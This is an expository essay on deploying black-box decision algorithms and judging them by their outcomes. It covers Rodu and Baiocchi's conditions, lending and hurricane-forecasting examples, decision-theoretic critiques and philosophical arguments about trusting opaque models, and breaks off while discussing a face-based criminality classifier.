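# Deploying black-box decision algorithms and judging them by their observed outcomes

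## What it means to deploy a black box and watch the results

A decision algorithm is a procedure that turns data about a case into a score, a recommendation or a decision that someone acts on. Banks use them to decide who gets a loan, hospitals use them to identify patients who need attention, and some courts consult them before setting a prison term. A few are short enough to write on an index card. Many others are black boxes, meaning that the people who must judge them cannot see or cannot follow how they work. Those people can still use the algorithm and compare its predictions with what happened.

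In *When black box algorithms are (not) appropriate*, the statisticians Rodu and Baiocchi (2020) gave the name "outcome reasoning" to the practice of deploying a black-box algorithm and judging it by its observed outcomes. They argued that it suits only problems where people can measure outcomes, correct the algorithm in time, tolerate the errors that accumulate until then, and accept an algorithm that may contradict their beliefs. To follow their argument, readers need some terms from statistics and from machine learning, the field that builds prediction rules from data.

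### Score, threshold, outcome

Most decision algorithms involve three steps that are easy to confuse. The algorithm turns the data into a score. Someone chooses a threshold, the cut-off that turns the score into a decision. The outcome comes later, sometimes by years.

The textbook chapter *Classification*, by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, uses the body mass index as an example of a score. The index is a person's weight in kilograms divided by the square of their height in metres. A doctor who treats 30 as the threshold for diabetes risk would classify someone who is 1.76 metres tall and weighs 95 kilograms as at risk, because their score is 30.7. The outcome is whether that person develops diabetes. The index also shows that a score need not come from machine learning or be very good.

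Different people often control different steps. A vendor may supply the score while the bank sets the threshold, so a bad decision can come from a sound score and a badly chosen threshold.

### Three sources of opacity

In *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons why an algorithm may be opaque. The first is secrecy, as when a company sells credit scores to banks but keeps the formula a trade secret. The second is lack of technical knowledge. A nurse could be given the complete program behind a hospital's alert system and not understand it, though a programmer could. The third is complexity. If a film recommendation system blends the outputs of two hundred smaller models, even its builders may be unable to say why it suggested a particular film.

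A court order can end secrecy and an expert witness can make up for missing knowledge, but neither helps much with complexity. Secrecy also depends on the person. A formula with six terms is a black box to a borrower who isn't allowed to see it, even though it is clear to the analysts who wrote it.

Rodu and Baiocchi observe that people defend a black-box algorithm in the same way whatever makes it opaque, by pointing out that it has predicted well. They suspect, though they offer no data, that this defence has particularly helped secretive vendors, whose buyers might otherwise have insisted on seeing how the algorithm works.

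### A lender and 1,000 applicants

"Predicted well" can mean several things, which a hypothetical example helps distinguish. Suppose a lender buys an algorithm that estimates each applicant's chance of default. Normally the lender would reject some applicants and never learn whether they would have repaid, so for this trial it lends to all 1,000. Of these, 100 default and 900 repay.

The algorithm had given 500 applicants a score of 1%, 350 a score of 10%, 100 a score of 30% and 50 a score of 60%. The lender labels everyone above 20% as high risk and would normally refuse them. Comparing the labels with the outcomes gives a two-by-two table.

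| | Defaulted | Repaid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled high risk | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Labelled low risk | 40 | 810 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Statisticians call the outcome they are trying to detect "positive". In lending that is usually default, even though it is the bad outcome. A false positive is therefore a borrower who repays but was labeled high-risk, and a false negative is a borrower who defaults but was labeled low-risk.

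The false positive rate is the share of good borrowers whom the algorithm labels high-risk, here 90 of 900, or 10%. The false negative rate is the share of defaulters it misses, here 40 of 100, or 40%. Precision is the share of high-risk labels that are correct, here 60 of 150, or 40%. A refused applicant might well ask about precision, because six in ten people with the same label would have repaid the loan. False positives harm applicants, who are refused loans they would have repaid, while false negatives harm the lender, who loses money.

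Accuracy, the share of all labels that are right, can be very misleading, though it is the measure most people use. With its 20% threshold, the algorithm is right in 870 cases, or 87%, while a rule that labels everyone low risk without looking at any applications is right in 90%.

Moving the threshold changes which applicants get loans, and therefore the outcomes, but not the applicants' scores. Suppose each default costs the lender $5,000 and each good borrower it turns away costs it $1,000 in lost profit.

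| Threshold | Refused | False positive rate | False negative rate | Precision | Accuracy | Cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 45% | 5% | 19% | 59% | $430,000 |
| 20% | 150 | 10% | 40% | 40% | 87% | $290,000 |
| 50% | 50 | 2% | 70% | 60% | 91% | $370,000 |
| Refuse nobody | 0 | 0% | 100% | none | 90% | $500,000 |

A 50% threshold gives the fewest errors, which matches the general result in *Classification* that one half is the best cut-off when both kinds of error cost the same. Here the costs differ, so refusing an applicant with default probability p is cheaper when 5,000p > 1,000(1 − p), or p > 1/6. The 20% threshold is consistent with that rule for every score in the example, and it saves the lender $80,000 compared with the 50% threshold. An applicant who weighed the two errors differently would choose a different threshold.

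Calibration is a property of the score and doesn't depend on the threshold. A score is calibrated if, among all the cases that receive a given value, the outcome occurs at that rate. The lender's algorithm is perfectly calibrated: 5 of the 500 applicants with a score of 1% defaulted, 35 of the 350 at 10%, 30 of the 100 at 30%, and 30 of the 50 at 60%. These rates describe groups and should not be read as any one person's probability, since further information might have separated the 30 defaulters at the 30% mark from the 70 who paid. A calibrated score can also be useless. An algorithm that gave all 1,000 applicants a score of 10% would be perfectly calibrated, but it wouldn't help the lender choose among them.

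### Held-out data and a record in use

All these rates require cases with known outcomes, which are easiest to find in past records. An analyst with five years of old loans sets some aside, builds the algorithm on the rest, and then has it predict the outcomes of the loans set aside. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the simple trick on which machine learning depends. Without it, an algorithm could score perfectly by memorising the cases it was built on and still be useless for any others.

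The logic is that of a sample survey. Write f(x) for the prediction from an applicant's data x, y for what happened, and ℓ for the penalty attached to a wrong prediction (say, 1 for an error and 0 otherwise). The held-out test yields the average penalty over the n cases set aside:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The lender wants to know the expected penalty on a fresh case, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) sets out the conditions that must hold before we can treat the average penalty on held-out cases as an estimate of R(f). The held-out cases must have played no part in building the algorithm, they must be drawn independently from the same population as the fresh cases, and there must be enough of them.

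How many records are enough depends on which rate is being estimated. In the loan example, the false positive rate is estimated from 900 good borrowers, so its margin of error is about 2 percentage points either way. The false negative rate is estimated from only 100 defaulters, so its margin is about 10 points. When the outcome that matters is rare, even a large archive may give only a rough estimate of how often the algorithm misses it.

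The requirement of a single population is harder to meet, and more data from the same archive will not help. Old loans went to the people who applied then, under the interest rates and job market of the time. A lender that has since begun advertising to students will have few records of borrowers like them.

Once deployed, the algorithm scores people who are applying now, staff act on the scores or ignore them, and the outcomes come in over the following months or years. Nobody could have fitted the algorithm to those outcomes, because they did not yet exist. The record of these outcomes covers the people the algorithm is actually used on, and it reflects what staff do with the scores. However, it builds up slowly, and the algorithm's errors affect real people.

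A model that does better on held-out data may not do better with real users. *Deep learning for recommender systems* (Steck, Baltrunas and colleagues, 2021) describes Netflix's trials of neural networks with many layers for recommending films and shows. In some cases the new models did significantly better than other methods on held-out viewing data. When Netflix ran live comparisons with members, some of the gains disappeared, and in rare cases the new model did worse.

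Part of the problem was that the held-out tests counted clicks or plays, whereas the company wanted lasting satisfaction. A more powerful model given the wrong target will hit that target more accurately. The people and viewing habits in the old data also differed from those in live use. Steck and colleagues don't report how often the held-out and live results diverged. After they revised their held-out measures, deep learning brought large improvements both on past data and with live members, so the held-out tests were useful. But Netflix still needed the live comparisons to find out which of those tests were reliable.

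### The common task framework

In what researchers call the common task framework, many teams compete on one held-out test. The statistician David Donoho, in *50 Years of Data Science* (2017), follows the linguist Mark Liberman in tracing it to a dispute over machine translation. In the 1960s J. R. Pierce of Bell Labs judged that field to be full of "glamor and deceit", and American research on it nearly stopped for decades. DARPA, the US defence research agency, revived translation research in the late 1980s through contests. The national standards institute, NIST, kept the test data secret and judged the entries, so a team with an elegant theory but poor translations would publicly lose.

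The best-known contest of this kind is the Netflix Prize, which ran from 2006 to 2009 and offered $1 million to whoever could beat the company's own rating predictor, Cinematch, by 10%. It had all five features that Rodu and Baiocchi list. The data were curated by Netflix, which prepared a file of about 100 million star ratings from 480,189 customers for 17,770 films. They were also static, in that every team worked from the same file. The task was well defined, since teams had to predict how many stars, from one to five, a given customer gave a given film on a given date. Everyone accepted one measure, the root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between the predicted and actual ratings. It is roughly the size of a typical error in stars, with large errors counting extra.

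The fifth feature was a hidden test set of 2.8 million more ratings. Teams could submit predictions every day and learn their score on half of these ratings, while the other half decided the winner. Only the judges knew which ratings were in which half. This was a safeguard because even a team acting in good faith, if it submits hundreds of times and keeps whatever improves its score, will gradually fit its predictions to chance features of the ratings it gets feedback on. The safeguard seems to have worked. The winning entry's error was 0.8554 on the half with feedback and 0.8567 on the half that decided the winner, and the gap was almost the same for Cinematch (0.9514 and 0.9525), which nobody had tuned to either half.

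According to Rodu and Baiocchi, such a victory supports only a claim of the form "Algorithm A performs better than Algorithm B on these data sets". This claim is a comparison, so it doesn't establish whether the better algorithm is good enough. The Netflix winner's predictions were still off by about 0.86 of a star, compared with about 1.05 for guessing each film's average rating. The claim also applies only to existing data and the agreed measure. If the lender's thresholds were judged by accuracy, for example, the 50% cut-off would win but cost the lender $80,000.

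Donoho is more generous, arguing that a rule that wins such a contest has necessarily been tested and so is "essentially ready for immediate deployment". He adds in a footnote that Netflix never implemented the winning algorithm. According to a news report that Vicki Boykis quotes in the newsletter *Normcore Tech*, Netflix said this was because the gain didn't justify the engineering effort and because its business was moving from mailing DVDs to streaming. Netflix did deploy some other algorithms from the contest.

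Donoho has a point when future cases closely resemble past ones, as they may in reading fingerprints or printed text. But when Netflix mailed out discs, a star rating was the main sign that a customer had watched a film, and streaming gave the company other things to observe and predict. The episode doesn't show that the winner would have predicted ratings badly, but no score on the hidden ratings could have revealed that predicting them was becoming less important.

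This matters little for film ratings. Rodu and Baiocchi imagine a county court that holds the same kind of contest for a tool to predict reoffending. Company A wins with an algorithm too complex for anyone to follow. Company B comes second with an algorithm it keeps secret, and Company C comes third with a simple formula it is willing to publish. The ranking may be sound, but it is based on past defendants, and the court needs a tool for future ones.

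## Judging by outcomes and judging by how a model works

A lender choosing a tool for next year's applicants can judge it by more than its past performance if it can see how the tool works. Suppose the tool is a regression, a formula that adds up weighted facts about each applicant. The lender's analysts would expect missed payments to raise the predicted risk of default and years in the same job to lower it. If the weight on missed payments were negative, so that missing payments made an applicant seem safer, the analysts would look for a mistake, no matter how well the formula had performed on old loans.

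Rodu and Baiocchi use the term "model reasoning" for judging an algorithm by whether its structure and parameters fit what people know or believe about the problem. It involves two checks before deployment. One is a technical check of whether the model's errors behave as its assumptions require (whether they scatter evenly, say, or grow with the size of the loan). In the other, the analysts and the people concerned compare the fitted weights with their beliefs. Those people have then agreed to the model, for reasons they can state, before it makes its first real mistake.

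Someone who reasons from outcomes makes neither check. They pick a measure of error, like the penalty ℓ in a held-out test, and track it as new cases come in, without considering how the algorithm works. Their beliefs affect the judgment mainly through the choice of measure, as when the lender counts a default as five times as costly as turning away a good borrower.

Baiocchi and Rodu (2021), in *Reasoning Using Data*, add warranted reasoning, in which the study's design justifies the conclusion. Their examples are randomised trials and sampling. If the lender picks 500 of its 10,000 old loans by lottery and finds that 8% defaulted, it can estimate that the rate for all 10,000 is within about 2.4 percentage points of 8%, because every loan had the same chance of selection. The lender doesn't need a theory of why people default. Similarly, in a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the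 drug, so the patients who get it don't differ systematically from those who don't. A held-out test has some of the same justification, but only for conclusions about the population its cases came from.

### Breiman's two cultures

In *Statistical Modeling* (2001), the statistician Leo Breiman estimated that 98% of his field belonged to a "data modeling" culture. They assumed a mathematical form for the process behind the data, estimated its parameters and tested the fit. The other 2%, along with many people outside statistics, treated the process as unknown and looked for any function that predicted well.

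Breiman had joined the minority while working as a consultant. The US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to know which chemical compounds contained chlorine, but had too few chemists to read all the mass spectra, which record the weights of the fragments a compound breaks into. Breiman used 25,000 compounds of known structure to build a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, and tested it on another 5,000. It was right about 95% of the time, both for compounds with chlorine and for those without. When he described the method to a friend, a prominent statistician, the friend first asked, "What's the model for the data?"

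The friend was asking for model reasoning, and the 95% figure was outcome reasoning. Chemical knowledge went into the 1,500 questions available to the tree, so people who judge an algorithm by its outcomes can still use what they know about the subject to build it. Judging by outcomes can also count against an algorithm. In an earlier project, Breiman tried to predict the next day's ozone level in Los Angeles from more than 450 weather variables, and he considered the project a failure because the final formula raised too many false alarms.

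He also thought the technical check in model reasoning was much weaker than his colleagues supposed. In a simulation with seven variables, he made the true relationship more and more curved, and the standard tests didn't reject a straight-line model until the curvature was extreme. Several models could pass the same tests and give different pictures of how nature worked, so a model that experts can read and approve may still be wrong. This criticism also matters for Rodu and Baiocchi, because they prescribe model reasoning wherever outcome reasoning is unsuitable.

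According to Baiocchi and Rodu, Breiman was describing a community that made progress through outcome reasoning, though he doesn't seem to have fully realised it. Their change of terms is useful because people can judge the same algorithm either way. The lender could read the weights in its regression, or ignore them and count defaults. In a paper whose journal version appeared in 2023, Rodu and Baiocchi then asked when counting outcomes alone is enough. They also fault Breiman's approach for encouraging analysts to leave experts and laypeople out of the process.

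### A common currency

Outcome reasoning suits black boxes because all algorithms for the same task produce the same kind of output. Suppose a shop wants to forecast tomorrow's sales and is considering a decision tree and a time-series formula that uses recent sales and its own recent errors. No branch of the tree corresponds to a weight in the formula, so an expert would have to translate one into the other's terms before comparing how they model the shop's sales. But each produces a number for tomorrow, and the shop can see tomorrow evening which was closer.

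Judging by outcomes saves more work as the number of algorithms grows. Comparing 100 algorithms in pairs by how they work would take 4,950 comparisons, while ranking them by outcomes takes only 100 scores. Rodu and Baiocchi compare model reasoning to barter, in which each trade depends on the particular goods and on what both parties need. They compare outcome reasoning to an economy with money, where traders can compare very different goods by price, and ask readers to imagine how fast each economy would develop. Outcome scores also share a drawback with prices, since both leave out nearly everything about the things being compared.

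Laypeople can also follow the comparison. A borrower who couldn't read either program can understand that one missed 40 defaulters and the other missed 55. Rodu and Baiocchi suspect that non-technical people have become overconfident about black boxes because such comparisons are easy to understand, but they don't test this.

Judging a black box by its outcomes is convenient, but it delays objections. If a regression gives weight to an applicant's postcode, a tenants' group can object before the lender makes any loans. With a black box, the group has to wait until errors have harmed some applicants. Even then, the cause may remain unknown. Rodu and Baiocchi note that a common remedy for a failing black box is to add data and fit it again, often without finding out what went wrong.

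### Four conditions, and then degrees

Philosophers disagree about whether a good record can justify trust on its own. Rodu and Baiocchi ask the more practical question of which problems allow people to rely on one. They want stakeholders, meaning anyone with a claim to judge the algorithm, to check whether the problem meets four conditions before anyone compares algorithms.

Measurement means being able to compare the algorithm's outputs with actual outcomes on future cases. For example, a film service can see whether a customer watched a recommended film and liked it. Rodu and Baiocchi write that using a black box without measurement requires faith.

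Adaptability means that people can correct the algorithm fast enough for the correction to matter. Predicting US presidential elections may not meet this condition. Voters' priorities can shift between elections, so what people learn from a wrong prediction may be out of date by the next election.

Resilience means the people affected can tolerate the errors that accumulate in the meantime. A poor film recommendation wastes an evening, but a wrong prediction about a defendant may lead to years in prison.

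Agnosis means that the people concerned can accept an algorithm that may contradict their beliefs. These can be factual beliefs (for example, that taller people tend to eat more) or moral ones (for example, that race should play no part in a credit score).

Outcome reasoning is suitable if a problem meets all four conditions. Otherwise, the problem calls for model reasoning. Because the rule depends on the problem, an algorithm's better score on old data doesn't change which kind of reasoning is needed.

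But few real problems meet or fail a condition completely, and Rodu and Baiocchi accept that a yes-or-no test is too strict. Their example is a Pew Research Center study of which members of Congress posted on Facebook about sexual assault. The researchers labelled about 500 of 44,792 posts by hand, trained an algorithm on those, let it label the rest and spot-checked a small number. Under the strict rule, the study fails the measurement condition, because the purpose of the algorithm was to avoid reading every post. Rodu and Baiocchi think most people would be comfortable with it anyway, mainly because mistakes would do little harm.

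So they argue that how much measurement a problem needs depends on its resilience. A few checks were enough for the Pew study. If its results could redirect millions of dollars, they would want more, and if nobody could tolerate an error, people would have to check every post. A substitute measure must also track the real outcome more closely as tolerance for error falls. They give no numerical thresholds and leave the full version to later work.

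Sampling can supply some of the missing numbers. If researchers checked 500 of the algorithm's labels at random and found 10% wrong, the error rate for all the posts would probably lie within 2.6 points of that. The stakeholders would still have to decide whether 10% was too much. And if the strict rule is relaxed into a matter of degree, an objector can no longer win the argument by showing that nobody can measure the outcomes, because a vendor can reply that the errors are tolerable and a little measurement is enough.

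### Scoring hurricane forecasts

Hurricane forecasting meets the conditions unusually well. Every six hours the US National Hurricane Center forecasts where the centre of each storm will be at set times over the next five days. After the season its staff compare those forecasts with the "best track", their reconstruction of where the storm went. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, define track error as the distance between the forecast position and the best-track position. They also calculate skill, the percentage improvement over a simple baseline:

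skill = 100 × (e_b − e_f) / e_b

Here e_f is the forecast's error and e_b is the baseline's error. The baseline extrapolates from the storm's current motion and the behaviour of past storms, using no information about the current atmosphere. Storms that are hard to predict tend to raise both errors, so skill partly adjusts for a difficult year.

The Center first used AI models in live forecasting in 2025, and the most successful came from Google DeepMind. Conventional models solve the physical equations of the atmosphere on supercomputers. DeepMind's model starts from a snapshot of the current atmosphere and predicts from patterns in historical storm tracks and in weather data going back to 1940, according to the meteorologist Michael Lowry in Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). The table gives the average track errors for 2025 in nautical miles, with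 both forecasts scored on the same cases.

| Hours ahead | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, DeepMind | Eastern Pacific, official | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

At three days in the Atlantic, DeepMind's error was 18% smaller than the official forecast's, giving it a skill of 77% against 72%, though Cangialosi and colleagues describe its short-range advantage there as slight. Anyone trained in meteorology can discuss the equations in the GFS, a leading American physics-based model, but in 2025 its five-day Atlantic forecasts were off by 362 nautical miles, more than twice DeepMind's error.

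The five-day figures come from only 59 forecasts in the Atlantic and 49 in the eastern Pacific. Many of these forecasts came six hours apart for the same storm and tend to share errors, so the official forecast's small five-day lead in the Atlantic means very little. A second season is more informative. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), also by Lowry, gives figures through 6 September 2026 for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific together. DeepMind's model again had smaller track errors than the official forecast, by as much as 30% at five days, and was about as accurate on storm strength.

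The people evaluating the model's forecasts are not entirely independent of its developers. The DeepMind team's paper on the model, *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026), lists Cangialosi and Martinez as authors, along with James Franklin, who compiled the 2026 figures. But outsiders can do much of the checking. The National Hurricane Center's *Forecast Verification* page has a file of individual official forecast errors going back to 1970, and DeepMind released the model openly in August 2026 (Google DeepMind, *WeatherNext*, 2026). The model is therefore a black box mostly because of its complexity rather than secrecy.

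Published scores also help readers check what officials tell them. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett said the official forecast surpasses any individual model. The National Hurricane Center's tables for 2025 show that DeepMind's model predicted storm tracks more accurately than the official forecast at most lead times.

Adaptability has had a good test too. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs its own AI model, which in 2025 was excellent on storm tracks but had no skill on storm strength. *Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging* (2026) reports that the model's multi-run version forecast winds 23 to 30 knots too weak beyond the first 12 hours. In August 2026 the Centre's researchers published a correction, described in *Improving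 tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026). When they applied it to the 2025 storms, the error in strength fell to about a third of its previous size, Local 10 reports. The correction covers only the single-run version so far. Because hurricanes obey the same physics every year, a lesson from one season is still useful in the next.

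The outcomes showed the fault but not its cause. Lowry traces much of the fault to coarse training data in which hurricanes tend to look too weak. DeepMind had avoided the problem by adding historical records of hurricane strength. Developers who judge a model by its results still benefit from knowing how it was made.

A bad forecast can leave a town in a storm's path without warning, so resilience in this case comes mostly from how forecasters use the model rather than from low stakes. Dan Brown, the Center's operations chief, says in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that individual models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next. Specialists decide which models to trust for a given storm and blend them. In 2026 the Center added DeepMind's model to some of the averages it uses as guidance, so a single bad run from that model needn't become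 the official forecast.

Average track error also doesn't measure how steady a model's forecasts are. When Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the smallest average track error, but its forecasts jumped about while the official track moved steadily east. Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. An emergency manager deciding whether to evacuate an island may prefer a slightly less accurate forecast that doesn't reverse itself every six hours, so the Center knowingly gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts steady.

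Meteorologists had good reasons to think that forecasting a storm's strength required fine detail about its inner core, which DeepMind's model lacks. Yet in 2025 its two-day forecasts of Atlantic wind speed were off by an average of 12.3 knots, compared with 13.1 for the official forecast and 15.5 for one of the main high-resolution hurricane models. In the eastern Pacific at five days, however, DeepMind's model was off by 16.7 knots and the high-resolution model by 12.0, so fine detail may still be necessary at longer range. Forecasters could use the model without first settling whether such detail is necessary, although Hogsett says they would like to know why it gives the answers it does, and researchers are working on that.

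### A fund and a family

The forecasters at the Center share a mission and broadly agree about what counts as success, but people in finance often want different things from the same algorithm. Rodu and Baiocchi imagine a high-frequency trading group that wants to predict how pairs of stocks move together at a given instant, so it can spread its risk. Nobody can observe that quantity directly, but the group can monitor whether its holdings gain value while it uses the algorithm. It has large reserves and only wants profit. Rodu and Baiocchi think all four conditions hold, so the group can use a black box.

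Suppose the manager of a family's wealth is considering a similar algorithm. The family wants to know whether the algorithm's trades will fit their beliefs about the market and their ethics, which rules out agnosis. Resilience may fail as well. Losing $5 million before anyone corrects the algorithm would nearly ruin a family with $6 million, though a group with $2 billion could carry on. The family should ask for a model it can examine, even if the black box has the better record.

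Neither party has made a mistake. Rodu and Baiocchi call the four conditions MARA(s), using the conditions' initials and an s for the stakeholders, to show that the answer depends on who is judging. But their verdict on the trading group is a little generous. Holdings rise in a rising market even when the predictions are poor, so the group would also need to know what it would have earned without the algorithm.

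### Populations outside the sample

The economists Dominitz and Manski (2024) object to ranking algorithms on test data. In *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory*, they argue that contests and held-out tests cannot yield general lessons about future populations. Breiman had written that his approach assumed only that the data are independent draws from some unknown distribution. Dominitz and Manski suspect he also assumed that future cases would come from that same distribution, and they point out that analysts now run such tests even where this is false. The statistician David Cox raised a similar worry in his 2001 reply to Breiman. Cox accepted that a black box might be preferable when new cases closely resemble the old ones, but thought that prediction under quite different conditions became increasingly tentative without some understanding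 of the underlying process.

Their alternative is statistical decision theory, which the mathematician Abraham Wald developed between 1939 and 1950. The analyst first lists every "state of nature" s considered possible. Each state pairs a population that might have produced the training data with a population that might supply the future cases. Let ψ be the training data, c the procedure that turns data into a prediction, and L the loss. The regret of c in state s is its average loss over all the training samples that might have arisen, minus the smallest loss anyone could have achieved by knowing s:

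regret(c, s) = E_s[L(c(ψ), s)] − min_d L(d, s)

Dominitz and Manski favour the procedure whose largest regret over all the states is as small as possible.

One of their results applies directly to a lender that has begun advertising to students. Suppose 80% of its future applicants resemble past ones, of whom 10% defaulted, and 20% are students, about whom it has no records. If it assumes nothing about the students, its overall default rate could be anything from 8% (no student defaults) to 28% (they all do). Predicting the old rate of 10% could therefore be wrong by 18 points. Predicting the midpoint, 18%, limits the miss to about 10 points. With K old records, where p is the share of future applicants whom those records represent, and with squared error as the loss, the largest regret of the midpoint rule is

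¼ [p²/K + (1 − p)²]

With p = 0.8 and K = 1,000, this comes to 0.01016. With K = 1,000,000, it comes to 0.01000. The square root is about 0.10 in both cases, or 10 percentage points. The extra 999,000 old records make almost no difference because none of them are about students.

Nobody expects every student to default, so a lender could reasonably narrow the range. It would have to state its beliefs about students, who could dispute them before it made any loans. The method therefore restores some of the early debate that is lost with outcome reasoning, without requiring anyone to examine how the algorithm works.

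The four conditions answer the objection only in part. Rodu and Baiocchi agree that winning a contest is no basis for predicting how an algorithm will perform on future cases. Their response is to keep testing the algorithm after it is deployed. If measurement holds, the lender will see the students' defaults as they happen, and if adaptability holds, it can correct the algorithm before it has lent to many more of them. The lender then relies on detecting when the future differs from the past, rather than assuming that it won't.

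But the first group of students still gets an untested algorithm, and none of the conditions includes an estimate of the harm it could do. Resilience requires people to tolerate errors of unknown size. Maximum regret can provide such an estimate in simple cases. If the lender plans for an 18% default rate on 1,000 loans and the true rate is 28%, it faces 100 extra defaults, or $500,000 at $5,000 each, and it can decide in advance whether it could survive that loss. The calculation is much harder for complicated algorithms. Dominitz and Manski acknowledge that no general method exists for finding the best procedure and that analysts must proceed case by case. Evaluating even one large neural network this way would mean retraining it on every simulated training sample, in every state the analyst thought possible.

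## Whether a good record is reason enough to trust a black box

Dominitz and Manski doubt that a record on old cases carries over to new ones. Suppose a hospital can set that worry aside, because its black box has predicted well for years on patients like those it treats today. Some doctors would still hesitate to rely on predictions that nobody can explain. The argument that they may rely on them has three premises and a conclusion:

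1. What justifies using a tool is evidence that it reliably gives good results in the conditions of use.
2. An explanation of how the tool works is neither necessary for that evidence nor a substitute for it.
3. A black box can supply such evidence.
4. Therefore people can be justified in using a black box that nobody can explain.

DeepMind's hurricane forecasts support the third premise, since anyone can compare them with the storms' actual tracks. Most of the dispute is about whether evidence of reliability is enough to justify trust, and whether explanations add anything to that evidence.

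### London's argument from medicine

The philosopher Alex John London defends this position for medicine. He points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and it is still uncertain why it works. In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) reject London's conclusion but report similar examples from other writers, including penicillin and electroconvulsive therapy.

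London also describes treatments that doctors could explain and that did harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because, in theory, removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed the theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because participants taking the supplements were developing cancer and dying more often than those who weren't.

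London contrasts medicine with structural engineering. An engineer can explain why a bridge will stand because engineers know nearly all the relevant causes. Doctors often know only some of the causes that affect their patients, so a careful test is a better guide than a plausible theory. In such fields, London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice". Suppose a black box finds 92 of every 100 cancers on scans and a readable model finds 88, with the same number of false alarms. Among 10,000 people with cancer, choosing the readable model means missing 400 more cases.

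London wants more than a good score before doctors trust an algorithm. He wants regulators to restrict each one to the tasks it has been tested on and to require trials that compare it with standard care and measure patient outcomes. He also wants its accuracy rechecked as medical practice changes.

### Why past success may not be enough

In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, the philosopher Eamon Duede (2022) denies that past success alone can justify relying on deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks. Duede calls such a justification "brute inductive". One version appeals to the record of deep learning in general, but nobody has counted all the failed attempts to train a model. Another appeals to a particular model's score on data held out from training, which Duede finds insufficient for two reasons.

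One problem is underspecification. Training can produce many models that score equally well on the same test but behave very differently in use, so a hospital can't tell from the score how the model it bought will behave. The other problem is that many real-world quantities have fat tails, meaning that extreme cases are much more common than a bell curve would suggest. A test set will include some of these cases and miss many others.

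A clean record can rule out only some rates of serious error. Suppose a hospital's algorithm makes no serious errors in 1,000 independent test cases. If its true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)^1000, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 0.3%. The record is therefore compatible with about 300 serious errors among the next 100,000 patients. The hospital could plan for that if every error did about the same amount of harm. But if the distribution of harm has a fat tail, a single error might do more harm than all the others combined, and a record with no errors contains no information about how severe that error would be.

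Duede considers the reply that people have always relied on instruments they couldn't explain. Galileo kept improving his telescopes although the optics of his time couldn't account for refraction, and alchemists tested acids with litmus centuries before anyone knew about pH. Duede thinks they were entitled to rely on these instruments because a consistent physical process connected each instrument to what it measured. A deep learning model's output comes from a fitted mathematical function with no such direct connection to the world. Aspirin is more like litmus than like a neural network, so this distinction also weakens London's comparison with drugs.

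According to Duede, trust in experts isn't a model for trusting a black box either. A physicist can accept a theorem on a mathematician's word, but only because someone can check the proof. Nobody can check a neural network's reasons this way, and it may not have any.

Duede still believes that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning. He looks to new and still fragile techniques that probe how models behave by experimenting on them. His objection is also weaker when a model's record comes from actual use rather than from a test on held-out data. DeepMind's model now has a record over two seasons of storms that formed after its developers trained it. But even that record covers only the kinds of storm that have occurred so far.

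### Evidence besides the record

If past success isn't enough, supporters of black boxes need to identify what else counts as evidence. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) propose computational reliabilism. It is based on reliabilism, the philosophical view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer understands the process. In their example, an imaginary program calculates chemotherapy doses. Medical staff are justified in believing its results if the program is reliable, even though they can't follow its calculations.

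They define the view by comparing two probabilities. Let T mean that the program's next set of results is trustworthy. Then

P(T | a reliable process produced the earlier results) > P(T | an unreliable process produced them by luck)

The inequality is easy to satisfy, since 51% against 50% would be enough. Nearly everything therefore depends on how people find out that a process is reliable, and Durán and Jongsma list four kinds of evidence. Developers can compare the program's answers with known solutions and experimental data, and use robustness analysis to check whether a result reflects something real or only a quirk of the model. They can also look at how well the methods used to design, code and run the program have worked elsewhere, and draw on expert judgement.

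Durán had developed the view for computer simulations with Nico Formanek in *Grounds for trust* (2019), which also requires that the sources used to judge a program reliable be reliable themselves. Later writers have extended the list. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) adds complementarity, usually understood as a person and an AI system doing better together than either does alone.

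Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, uses an example to explain why accuracy can't be the only evidence. In 2016 the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to separate criminals from non-criminals by their faces. Its AUC (area under the ROC curve) was 0.954, which means that a randomly chosen criminal would get a higher score than a randomly chosen non-criminal about 95% of the time. Guessing would give 0.5. When Wu and Zhang shuffled the labels and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it hadn't simply memorised the photographs.

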